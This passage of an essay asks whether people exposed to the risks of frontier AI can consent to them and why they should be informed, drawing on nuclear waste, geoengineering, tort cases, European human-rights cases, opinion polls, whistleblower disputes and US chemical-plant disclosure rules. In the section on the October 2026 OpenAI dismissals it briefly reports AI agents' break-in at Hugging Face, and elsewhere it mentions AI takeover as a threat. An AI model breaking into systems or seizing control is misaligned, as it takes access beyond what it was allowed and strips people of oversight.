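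This works well for the dam because the stakes differ so much from person to person. With a risk of extinction, everybody's life is at stake. If having one's life at stake justifies a veto, everyone has one and Hansson's problem returns. If it doesn't, people should have roughly equal votes, as in ordinary democracy.

In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) examined consent using the American plan to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. She began by disputing an argument economists often make, that workers accept dangerous jobs in return for higher wages. She argued that the people best able to give informed consent, who are well educated and not short of money, are the least willing to take such jobs. Those who do take them are mostly poor or badly educated, and so less able to consent. She wanted risk assessors to treat a risk as less acceptable when its potential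 victims are less likely to have freely agreed to it.

Her proposal avoids Hansson's dilemma by treating consent as a matter of degree. An engineer at Anthropic has come closer to accepting the risk of Anthropic's models than a farmer in Malawi who has never heard of the company, so imposing it on the farmer needs a better justification. The proposal doesn't require giving the farmer a veto, but it makes the farmer's lack of consent one consideration among several, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. This is a weaker protection than patients have in surgery, where a large benefit doesn't justify overriding a refusal.

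After the government abandoned Yucca Mountain, a federal commission recommended a "consent-based" process for choosing a site, with negotiations at the national, regional and local levels, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Deep Time* recounts. A town can refuse nuclear waste because the waste can go somewhere else, but a town that refused to host an AI company's data centre would still face the risk from the company's models.

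Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing it, recommend that researchers "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of the people they affect. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* finds this practically impossible when a technique changes the whole atmosphere, because nobody can opt out and many of those affected are not yet born.

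But Wong also thinks that critics are too quick to conclude that geoengineering is illegitimate because people cannot decide on it directly. They assume an ideal of participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it have deliberated and agreed. Someone who prefers representative democracy might accept a decision by elected legislators. This is a fair criticism, but it does little to justify an AI developer that goes ahead on its own authority, because neither the people affected nor their legislators have made a decision.

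Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. Their context is a worsening climate and slow action to stop it. To borrow their argument, a developer would have to name a comparable emergency and show that frontier AI was needed to deal with it.

Indigenous peoples have the best-developed practice of consent by a group. Under a 2007 United Nations declaration, governments should seek these peoples' free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their land. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the decision. Each people decides as a whole through its own institutions, so one dissenter need not block a project. Whyte, whom Wong quotes, argues that the consent process for geoengineering should begin with early research, follow the people's customary laws, and be designed jointly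 with them. This would address Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

Governments and Indigenous peoples still disagree about whether the right includes a veto, but the practice shows that a group can give or withhold consent without unanimity. To do so, the group needs institutions that its members recognise, and humanity as a whole has no such institutions. The practice also implies that a national vote in favour of AI would not count as the consent of an Indigenous people that makes such decisions for itself.

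### Using the product or staying put

A patient who silently holds out her arm to a nurse with a syringe has given tacit consent. Her gesture counts because everyone knows what it means and she could easily have pulled her arm away.

Someone who signs up for a chatbot agrees to terms of service, but this is hard to treat as tacit consent to the risks of AI. People consent to an act under a particular description, so someone who agrees to get help with a tax return has not thereby agreed to a chance of human extinction. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) warned that informed consent provides only limited justification even in medicine, where the procedures are far more careful than clicking "I agree". Most people have not signed up at all, and refusing to do so would not protect them from the risks.

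Another suggestion is that people consent to their society's risks by staying in it. In 1748, David Hume ridiculed the political version of this idea, comparing it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to a chemical plant can sometimes move away, though moving is a burden, but nobody can escape a pathogen that spreads worldwide by moving.

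Engineers and economists have also inferred consent from the risks people take elsewhere, arguing that people who willingly fly in aeroplanes implicitly accept any equally dangerous technology. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure for comparing the two risks, and that nobody has the probabilities for a new technology. Wong also points out that the method lets experts announce what the public has agreed to without asking anyone. The method assumes, too, that people's attitudes are the same in different areas of life and do not change. A woman who rides a motorcycle has shown that she will risk her own life for something she enjoys, but not that she would let a company risk her life, or her children's, for something the company wants.

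Some countries presume that people consent to donating their organs after death unless they have registered an objection. Defenders of this policy say that it respects people's choices as long as opting out is easy. Presumed consent could work for some uses of AI, such as training a model on a person's photographs, but it cannot work for a catastrophe because people who object have no way to opt out.

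### What reasonable people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under certain conditions, for example if they were fully rational and did not know whether they would gain or lose. John Rawls used the idea to defend principles of justice. It needs no forms or signatures, and Wong considers it perhaps the easiest model to apply to geoengineering.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes close to this approach. It uses an economic model to work out what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. This kind of calculation shows how the answer depends on assumptions, such as how much an extra year of growth is worth. But somebody has to choose those assumptions, and the planner is imaginary, so even if the planner would accept a 1% risk, that wouldn't mean any actual person has accepted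 it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls. We can defend fair terms by pointing out that they are fair, so saying that people would have agreed to them contributes nothing, and imaginary agreement does not improve unfair terms. Wong adds that people with different religions and ideas of a good life may not accept the same imaginary conditions.

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious and needs immediate surgery. They consider what she would have wanted because they cannot ask her. AI developers, however, can ask most of the people they endanger. A developer can use hypothetical consent for those who cannot answer, such as infants, but it would get better information about everyone else's wishes by asking them.

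### Elections, referendums and citizens' assemblies

Governments routinely impose risks on people without asking each one. A city council can raise a speed limit, for example, even though more people may die as a result. Most people accept that the council can do this without every resident's consent, because it has the authority to set speed limits and residents can vote the councillors out.

Häggström accepts that medicine's informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society, but he argues that AI developers still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject. He thought neither condition was met in August 2025.

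Consent through an elected government is the most promising of the substitutes, provided that the government decides how much risk to accept. A legislature could limit the risk that developers may impose and require them to show that they are within the limit. Failing to ban frontier AI leaves the work legal, but it does not show that legislators considered the risk and accepted it on the voters' behalf. When California's legislators required developers to publish safety documents, they did not decide how much risk Californians would bear.

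Elections are a crude measure of what voters think about any one subject. A voter may support a candidate because of taxes or abortion but dislike her position on AI. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). A voter who trusts neither party on AI cannot easily express her view of it by choosing between them.

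A referendum lets a country vote on a technological risk separately from other issues. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A referendum on AI would be harder to word, because Zwentendorf was one plant with a known design, whereas a yes to "frontier AI" would cover models that nobody has built yet. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors this kind of blanket permission. Voters could instead approve a particular limit for a fixed number of years, and then vote again.

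Most voters in a referendum also have little time to study the evidence. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen at random gets time to question experts before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024 with 60 people. An assembly can come much closer than a poll to meeting medicine's standards of disclosure and understanding, and its members can propose alternatives, as Hansson wanted.

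Members of a citizens' assembly understand the issue because they have spent weekends studying it, but the rest of the public has not. Nobody elected the members, so they have no authority to accept a risk for other people. A small assembly can also miss minorities. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that an assembly of 100 randomly chosen people includes nobody from that group is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. An assembly is therefore most useful as preparation for a decision by a legislature or the voters.

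All of these procedures bind people who disagree, and a majority can accept only so much on a minority's behalf. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that even consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery. If 51% of voters accepted a 10% risk of everyone's death, the other 49% would have a strong complaint, even if the vote was fair. It would be easier to defend to them a vote to accept a much smaller risk in return for benefits they would share.

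### Foreigners, children and future generations

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Even if all of them voted to accept the risks of American AI, the other 96% of the people at risk would have had no say. Austrians voted against opening their own nuclear plant, but they had no vote when Czechoslovakia began building one at Temelín, not far from the border.

Many writers on geoengineering hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. No world government exists to organise a global vote, but governments could negotiate a treaty. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, climate researchers whom Wong discusses, would accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Existing international bodies do not meet this standard, because many governments do not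 answer to their own people. A treaty would still give people outside the United States more of a say than an American law or a company's decision.

Children cannot vote, and they have the most years to lose. Their parents can speak for them, but they are supposed to decide for the child's good. A father who wants a cure for his own illness may be tempted to accept a risk that would be bad for his healthy daughter. He has only one vote, so he cannot choose differently for her than for himself.

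Future generations cannot appoint anyone to represent them. Shrader-Frechette objected to permanent burial of nuclear waste partly because the people most likely to suffer from a leak do not exist yet, so nobody can obtain their consent. The plan would also have ended monitoring, so later generations would not have known about leaks, and prevented them from retrieving the waste after fifty years. She proposed instead storing the waste for about a century where people could monitor and retrieve it, so that those alive later would have information and a choice.

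The same idea favours developing AI in ways that later generations could reverse. A government can withdraw a model that runs only on a company's own computers, but not one that millions of people have downloaded. Extinction or a successful takeover by AI systems would leave people no choice. After extinction there would be no later generations to complain, and philosophers disagree about whether we can wrong people by preventing them from existing. If humans survived a takeover, later generations would be born into a world they had never agreed to and could not change.

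Caution also has downsides. In *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity* (2000), Shrader-Frechette asked whether to spend billions securing nuclear waste to protect future people or to spend the money on needs today. Unlike future people, people today who would lose from slower AI development can argue their case.

### What polls show about public opinion

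Americans have told pollsters fairly consistently that AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said so and 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the October poll that Fortune reported, 64% said AI was moving too fast, and eight in ten wanted humans to keep control of it. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans, independents and every age group thought AI was moving too fast. In another YouGov poll, in May, 71% said so.

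In September, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented a Politico poll from the same month as a sign that most Americans believe what AI leaders have been telling them. If Landymore is right, such polls are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, since the public is partly repeating developers' warnings. The polls can still be good evidence of what people want once they have heard those warnings.

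People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not halt it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific uses. Given four options, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. On a separate question, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

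These questions do not show what probability of catastrophe people would accept, and neither do surveys that ask how likely a catastrophe is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate among people attending an event at Harvard was between a 40% and 60% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were not typical of the public. And a person who puts the risk at 50% may be more willing to accept it than someone who puts it at 5%.

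Pollsters could ask people for their Faust parameter, the highest extinction risk they would accept, but the result would depend on how the answers were combined. Suppose five people would accept risks of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. If each has a veto, the group accepts no risk. If they vote, a majority will accept anything up to 1%. The average of their answers is 2.62%, which four of the five would reject, so a headline that reported the average as the risk the public accepts could mislead readers.

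Even a perfect poll would not amount to public consent or refusal. A respondent gives an opinion to a stranger, usually without having studied the subject, and knows that her answer binds nobody. If she says that AI is moving at about the right pace or too fast, she has not permitted or vetoed anything. And a sample of about a thousand people cannot give permission for everyone else.

Opinions still matter as evidence of what people would decide if asked properly. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and her sister remembers her saying over dinner that she would never want one. The remark was not a formal refusal, and the patient may have been badly informed or joking. But the surgeon can no longer assume she would agree, and if there is time to wake her, he should ask. Developers who believe the public would accept the risks of frontier AI are in a similar position.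 In a Quinnipiac poll, three-quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a similar share wanted those companies to slow down or stop. People in other countries might answer differently, which is a reason to ask them as well.

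## Why people should be told of a risk they cannot refuse

Because people outside an AI company cannot decline its risks as a patient declines an operation, anyone who thinks they should hear about those risks needs a reason other than consent. There are at least five:

- People can take precautions only against dangers they know about.
- People plan their lives around what they expect to happen, so someone who hides a danger leaves them to plan on false beliefs.
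- Citizens can protest against a risk or vote for someone who will reduce it, but not if they have never heard of it.
- A person with a right to compensation cannot claim it unless she knows who endangered her and how.
- Someone who conceals a danger so that others will not resist it gets his way through their ignorance. He treats them merely as a means to his own ends, which Immanuel Kant thought was always wrong.

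### Explosives next door and an asteroid nobody can stop

All five reasons apply when a man stores explosives in a terraced house. If he tells the woman next door, she can move her bed to the far side of her house, put off buying a new kitchen, call the fire brigade, and photograph the crates in case she needs a lawyer. If he keeps quiet because he expects her to complain, he is also taking advantage of her ignorance.

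Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will kill everyone in a year, and nobody can stop it. Precautions, elections and lawsuits would be useless, but people could still plan. A student might leave university and go home, and a man who had not spoken to his brother for ten years might ring him. The astronomers have not put anybody in danger, so any duty they have to speak comes from people's interest in knowing how long they have left. A government that hid the news to keep the factories running would be using its citizens as a means to that end. If it hid the news to spare them a miserable year, it would not be using them, but it would be treating adults like children.

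Some people would prefer not to know. A doctor can withhold a genetic test result from a patient who does not want it, but no one can limit a public warning about an asteroid to the people who want to hear it.

A household could protect itself from extinction by AI no better than from an asteroid. But people are building the AI systems, and they could stop, or a government could stop them. One citizen cannot refuse the risk, but millions might get a law passed, so there is still a political reason to tell them about it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues make a similar argument in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). They call reliable information "close to a necessary condition" for governing AI well, and find it hard to imagine how a society could make its aircraft or nuclear plants safe without it. The political reason is weaker for people abroad, though their governments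 could press for a treaty if they knew enough.

The value of planning depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a woman of 35 has a 10% chance of dying from ordinary causes before she can draw her pension. If AI adds an independent 10% chance that nobody lives that long, her chance of never drawing it rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

She might save a little less, but she would be foolish to stop saving. If AI added a 50% chance, bringing the total to 55%, she might reconsider spending ten years training as a surgeon.

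After extinction nobody can sue, but people could ask beforehand to be paid for bearing the risk, provided they had heard of it.

Concealing a risk from people is wrong even if they can do nothing about it, but a company can easily avoid concealment. If it posts a frank report in English on its website, it has hidden nothing, even if almost nobody in Malawi will read it. Anyone who argues that the company should also make the effort to reach people has to identify something they could do with the information.

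People who are told of a risk they cannot refuse could often do something to prepare for it. Most of the catastrophes that count under California's law would leave nearly everyone alive. A family can keep some food and water in case a cyberattack cuts off the electricity, and a hospital can practise working without computers.

### Warning bystanders in American tort law

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that others wrongfully cause. American courts have had to decide when it requires someone to warn a stranger, and their best-known ruling on this question involved a psychologist.

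In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at the University of California at Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. They picked Poddar up, but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The therapist's superior then told staff to destroy the notes and take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

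Her parents alleged all this, and the judges assumed it was true in order to decide whether the parents could sue. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that they could sue the therapists. People do not ordinarily have to warn a stranger about what somebody else might do, but a therapist has a special relationship with his patient. If he concludes that the patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or should have by the standards of his profession, he must take reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning them or calling the police. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, so they owed her no warning.

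In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a whole neighbourhood. The county had custody of a violent boy who had said that, if released, he would kill a young child living near his mother. It sent him home on leave without telling his mother, the police or other parents, and within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that officials need not warn anyone about "nonspecific threats of harm directed at nonspecific victims". They reasoned that legislators had chosen to keep parole and probation knowing that the public would bear some risk. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought that having custody of the boy gave the county a duty to control him and to warn of the danger.

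An AI developer that notices a customer using its model to plan a murder is in a similar position to the therapist in *Tarasoff*. A judge who followed that case might expect the developer to warn the intended victim or call the police. If the customer has not chosen a victim, *Thompson* is a precedent for excusing the developer from warning everyone who lives nearby.

The comparison fits loss of control less well, because that danger comes from the developer's own product. A closer precedent is an earlier case that the *Thompson* judges discussed. California had placed a youth with homicidal tendencies in Mrs Johnson's home without telling her about him, and he attacked her. The court held that people who create a foreseeable danger must warn those who cannot readily discover it. Frontier AI developers create dangers that outsiders cannot readily discover. Mrs Johnson was one woman at a known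 address, however, and a court might hesitate to order a warning to eight billion people. But it could not excuse the developers on the ground that excused the county, because no legislature has decided how much risk from AI the public should bear.

Manufacturers, too, sometimes have to warn people other than their customers. The limits of that duty became clear after California sprayed the insecticide malathion over Los Angeles from helicopters to kill fruit flies. The federally approved label told users to keep malathion off their skin and to rinse it out of their eyes. California was supposed to pass these precautions on to residents. Instead it delivered flyers headed "No Health Hazard", which advised people to cover their cars because the spray could discolour the paint.

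One evening in March 1990, 14-year-old Juan Macias went outside to tell his father to cover the car, and a helicopter sprayed the pesticide malathion in his face. His eyes became red and painful, but his family didn't connect this with the spraying. They saw a doctor too late, and Juan became legally blind. The family sued the state and the manufacturers. They alleged that officials had left precautions out of the flyers about the spraying to suppress political opposition, and that the companies knew the flyers were misleading. If the family was right, the omission denied Juan a chance to protect himself and denied his neighbours a chance to object.

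In *Macias v. State of California* (1995), the Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturers had no duty to warn the residents, even if they knew about the flyers. The governor had declared an emergency, and the state was responsible for informing the public. The majority feared that companies could hamper the state's response if they had to contradict its warnings. Justice Mosk dissented, objecting that the majority had excused the companies from making any effort to get accurate warnings to the public.

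The majority's concern about competing warnings makes sense in an emergency, but here the result was that nobody told residents what was on the label. A developer that briefs a government on a dangerous model could similarly argue that it has done enough, but its argument would be weaker than the manufacturers' if no law required the government to inform the public.

### Two cases at the European Court of Human Rights

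People in Europe have obtained a right to information about industrial dangers by suing their governments. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it cannot rule against a company. A judgment that the state had a duty to inform people therefore does not show that the company had no such duty.

Forty women from Manfredonia, in southern Italy, brought the first of these cases. They lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory. In 1976 part of the plant exploded and released several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic, and 150 people went to hospital with acute poisoning. From 1988, an Italian decree required the company to report on its safety to two ministries, and required the mayor and the prefect, a government official, to tell residents about the hazards and what to do in an accident. The company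 filed its report in 1989, but the ministries did not respond until 1993. In December 1995, after the factory had permanently stopped making fertiliser, the mayor wrote that he had still not received their conclusions.

In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the women relied first on their freedom to receive information. The European Court of Human Rights held by eighteen votes to two that this freedom did not apply. It stops a government from blocking information that someone else wants to share, but in a case like this it does not require the government to collect and spread information itself. The court ruled unanimously for the women under the right to respect for private and family life, because Italy had left them waiting for years for information they needed to judge the risks of staying in the town.

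Italy had argued that the women should first have sought an urgent court order or filed a criminal complaint. The judges replied that an order would probably have closed the factory and a complaint might have led to its managers' conviction, but neither would have given the women any information. The judges treated information as something Italy owed the residents separately from safety or punishment.

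This is only limited help to people who cannot escape a risk. The judges relied on the fact that the residents of Manfredonia could have moved, and on the direct effect of the factory's toxic emissions on the women's lives. A person who fears an AI system that does not exist yet cannot point to anything like those emissions.

The second case concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul. As the city grew, people built houses beside it without permission, and in 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built one for his family. In May 1991, court-appointed experts warned that methane from the rotting waste could explode and that the tip had no means of preventing it. Some homes stood fifty metres away. Three of the four councils that received the report tried to have it set aside, and the authorities never showed that anyone had told the residents. On April 28, 1993, the methane exploded. Refuse buried about ten homes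 and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and held that people can, in principle, rely on this right to demand information about dangerous activities. The right to life is a better basis for a complaint about AI than the right to family life, because it does not depend on pollution reaching someone's home. But the case concerned a real and immediate danger to a small number of people at a known place.

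The European Court of Human Rights has since asked for more than individual warnings. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case over the dumping and burning of waste near Naples, it gave Italy two years to take measures including independent monitoring and a public information platform.

### Objections to warning the public

Warnings frighten people, and the fear may seem pointless if they can do nothing about the danger. Psychiatrists raised a version of this problem in *Tarasoff*, saying that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

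Warning people about every suspected danger can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The *Thompson* judges quoted a calculation, originally about locking people up, in which one person in 1,000 will kill and a test is 95% accurate. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly identifies 95 of the 100 killers but also wrongly identifies 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless people. Anyone who warned the neighbours about everyone it identified would raise more than fifty false alarms for every true one. A developer that issued a public alarm after every worrying test result could also raise mostly false alarms, and people might stop listening.

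This objection is a good reason to be careful about what counts as a warning, but a weak reason to stay silent about AI in general. Nearly three-quarters of Americans already worry that AI could threaten human survival. Better information might calm some of them and lead others to do something useful, such as pressing for safety standards. People who would rather not know the details don't have to read a public report. The objection is strongest against personal warnings to people who can neither prepare nor influence the decision.

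The public may also misunderstand what it reads. WLF (2021), a legal foundation sympathetic to business, argued that if courts punish companies for failing to warn of risks they did not know about, the companies will issue warnings too broad to be useful. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors suggest this fear is reasonable. But if companies had to warn only of risks they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for others, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that AI developers may already have an incentive to stay ignorant of their models' flaws. The *Tarasoff* judges compromised by holding therapists to what a competent colleague would have concluded. People can also misunderstand a risk when nobody warns them of it, as Juan Macias did when he went outside because he believed a reassuring flyer.

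People who know that a danger exists may still need a warning to learn the details. Some object that a further warning about frontier AI would add little, because everyone already knows of the danger and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have described it to the UN Security Council. The people living beside the Istanbul tip could see and smell the refuse, but they could not see the methane or read the experts' report. According to a summary of an earlier stage of the case by Lexploria, a legal research service, such information could reach them only if the authorities spread it.

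The public likewise knows in general terms that AI might be dangerous, but not what a developer found when it tested its latest unreleased model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. The objection therefore applies to another speech about extinction, but not to the release of test results.

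A more cynical worry is that companies will use warnings to shift the blame. Someone who swims past a danger sign bears some responsibility for what happens. After the explosion in Istanbul, a committee of experts assigned a quarter of the blame to the residents for settling near the tip, and Turkey told the European Court of Human Rights that Öneryıldız had chosen to live there illegally. The court rejected that argument because the authorities had tolerated the houses for years, taxed the residents and charged them for public services. It added that even if Turkey had informed the residents, it would still have been responsible for their deaths without taking practical measures to protect them. A gas-extraction system installed in time could have been effective at a reasonable cost.

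A warning can make someone partly responsible for a harm only if she could have avoided it by heeding the warning. Telling people about the risk of an AI takeover shifts no responsibility to them, because they cannot avoid a takeover as a swimmer can avoid dangerous water by staying on the beach. A developer may find it easier to shift blame to legislators who heard the warning and did nothing. Those legislators would deserve some of the blame, but the developer would remain responsible as well.

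### The company, the state and the employee

The developer has the strongest duty to inform the public because it creates the risk, profits from it and knows the most about it. It also has the most to lose from being open about it. Anderljung and colleagues compare AI developers' incentives to those of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid evidence that their products were harmful. They conclude that outsiders need to check what developers report.

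Governments can order those checks and reach people who would never visit a company's website. But they can also be slow, as in Manfredonia, where the company sent its report to the ministries and the people who lived beside the factory never heard what was in it. They may also have their own reasons for silence, as the Macias family alleged. If a developer reported a dangerous model only to officials, the public would likewise depend on those officials for the information. American laws on chemical plants reduce this dependence by making companies' reports available to the public.

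If both the company and the government stay silent, employees may be the only people left who know. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which asked for more freedom to speak. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about the risks of their systems and little obligation to share it. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from sharing it. Ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

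They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop threatening critics' financial benefits. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, and a culture in which employees could criticise the company openly. Their boldest request was for companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and should first use an anonymous channel if a good one existed.

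Hilton and colleagues claimed a right to warn, which is weaker than a duty to warn. An engineer who knows of a serious hidden danger has some duty to speak, since she helps to create it and may be one of very few people who know. But it is hard to insist on that duty if she would lose her job and savings by speaking. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections partly for this reason, and California has since passed some into law.

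A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything, according to the AI news site Bot Mutiny (*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

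The researchers give a different account. Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter described him as careful to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired him, Korbak and Jasmine Wang for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News reported that OpenAI did not explain its reasons in more detail.

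METR is the kind of independent organisation that Hilton and colleagues wanted employees to be able to approach. They also accepted limits on sharing confidential material, so we cannot use their principles to judge who was right unless we know what the three researchers sent. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and people who do not know exactly what the researchers did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe.

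## What chemical plants must tell their neighbours

American chemical plants have had to report their hazards to outsiders since 1986. Congress passed the first of these rules after accidents at two factories connected with the same company. The rules are a good example of disclosure on its own, because they give neighbours neither a veto nor a payment.

### Bhopal and Institute

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent about 40 tonnes of the chemical into the air over the city while people slept. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the business that ran the factory.

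*What is EPCRA?*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's introduction to the law that followed the Bhopal gas leak, says the leak killed or severely injured more than 2,000 people. That is far too low, since Indian officials later counted more than 3,700 deaths and over half a million injuries. Many residents ran, which made them breathe in more of the gas. A wet cloth over the face would have given some protection, but nobody had told them what the factory stored or what to do if it escaped.

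Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, and assured people there that the plant was safe. On August 11, 1985, the plant leaked a cloud of other chemicals, including an ingredient of the pesticide aldicarb. More than 130 people went to hospital, though nobody died. After the leak, it was hard to see Bhopal as a problem only for poor countries, and in October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It is the best-known right-to-know law, meaning one that makes firms tell the public about hazards they create.

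### What companies report under the 1986 act

The act created a commission in each state and a local emergency planning committee in each district. Each committee includes firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and the companies. Companies have four main duties.

| Duty | What the company reports | Who receives it | How the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | That it holds an extremely hazardous substance above a set quantity, and what planners need to know about it | State commission and local committee | By asking to read the committee's emergency plan |
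| Notice of releases | Any accidental release above a set quantity, immediately and then in a detailed written report | State and local officials | By asking for the written report |
| Chemical inventory | The hazardous chemicals it stores, with a safety data sheet on the properties and health effects of each | State commission, local committee and fire department | By asking the commission or committee |
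| Toxics Release Inventory | How much of each of more than 600 listed toxic chemicals it released or disposed of that year | EPA and the state | By searching EPA's online database |

Only the Toxics Release Inventory reaches the public without a request to an official. Everything else depends heavily on the local committee, and many committees have stopped working. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of state commissions in which 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, or about a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status. A person in a district without a working committee has a right to information but may find nobody to request it from.

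Companies can also withhold the exact identity of a chemical as a trade secret, but they have to justify this to EPA first. They cannot use the exemption to hide that they store something hazardous, or to leave a chemical's name out of the immediate notice of a release.

The Toxics Release Inventory is the most famous part of the act, and researchers have studied its effects on pollution extensively. But it is a poor guide to the danger of a disaster, because it covers what a plant released during the year, mostly in ordinary operation. A tank of chlorine that never leaks adds almost nothing to the plant's total, however many people live nearby. The tank at Bhopal, whose leak killed thousands of people, would have looked harmless in such an inventory until the year of the leak.

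### The risk management plan

Congress dealt with possible disasters in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act, and EPA issued the detailed rules in 1996. The resulting Risk Management Program applies to any site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in one process. In 2023 it covered 11,510 sites, including refineries, waterworks, food factories and farm suppliers. Each one has to send EPA a risk management plan and update it at least every five years. The plan has five main parts:

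1. **The worst-case scenario.** The company assumes that its largest vessel or pipe fails and releases everything in it. It works out how far the gas, fire or blast could cause serious harm, and how many people live within that distance.
2. **The alternative scenario.** The company describes a more likely accident that would still reach people outside the fence, such as a split hose or a leaking valve. It can assume ordinary weather and count on safety equipment like automatic shut-off valves.
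3. **The five-year accident history.** The company lists each release that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage, or that made neighbours evacuate or stay indoors. It gives the cause and what it changed afterwards.
4. **The prevention programme.** The company summarises how it looks for hazards, maintains equipment, trains staff, investigates accidents and audits its own compliance, which it must do every three years.
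5. **The emergency programme.** The company states whether its own staff would respond to a release or leave this to the local fire service, and how it coordinates with local officials.

The worst-case scenario also helps determine how strictly EPA regulates the plant. A process gets the lightest rules if no homes, schools, hospitals or other public places are within the worst-case distance and it has had no accident with consequences outside the site for five years. More complex or dangerous processes need a fuller prevention programme. For example, the company must review the safety of any change before making it.

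### A worked example with one ton of chlorine

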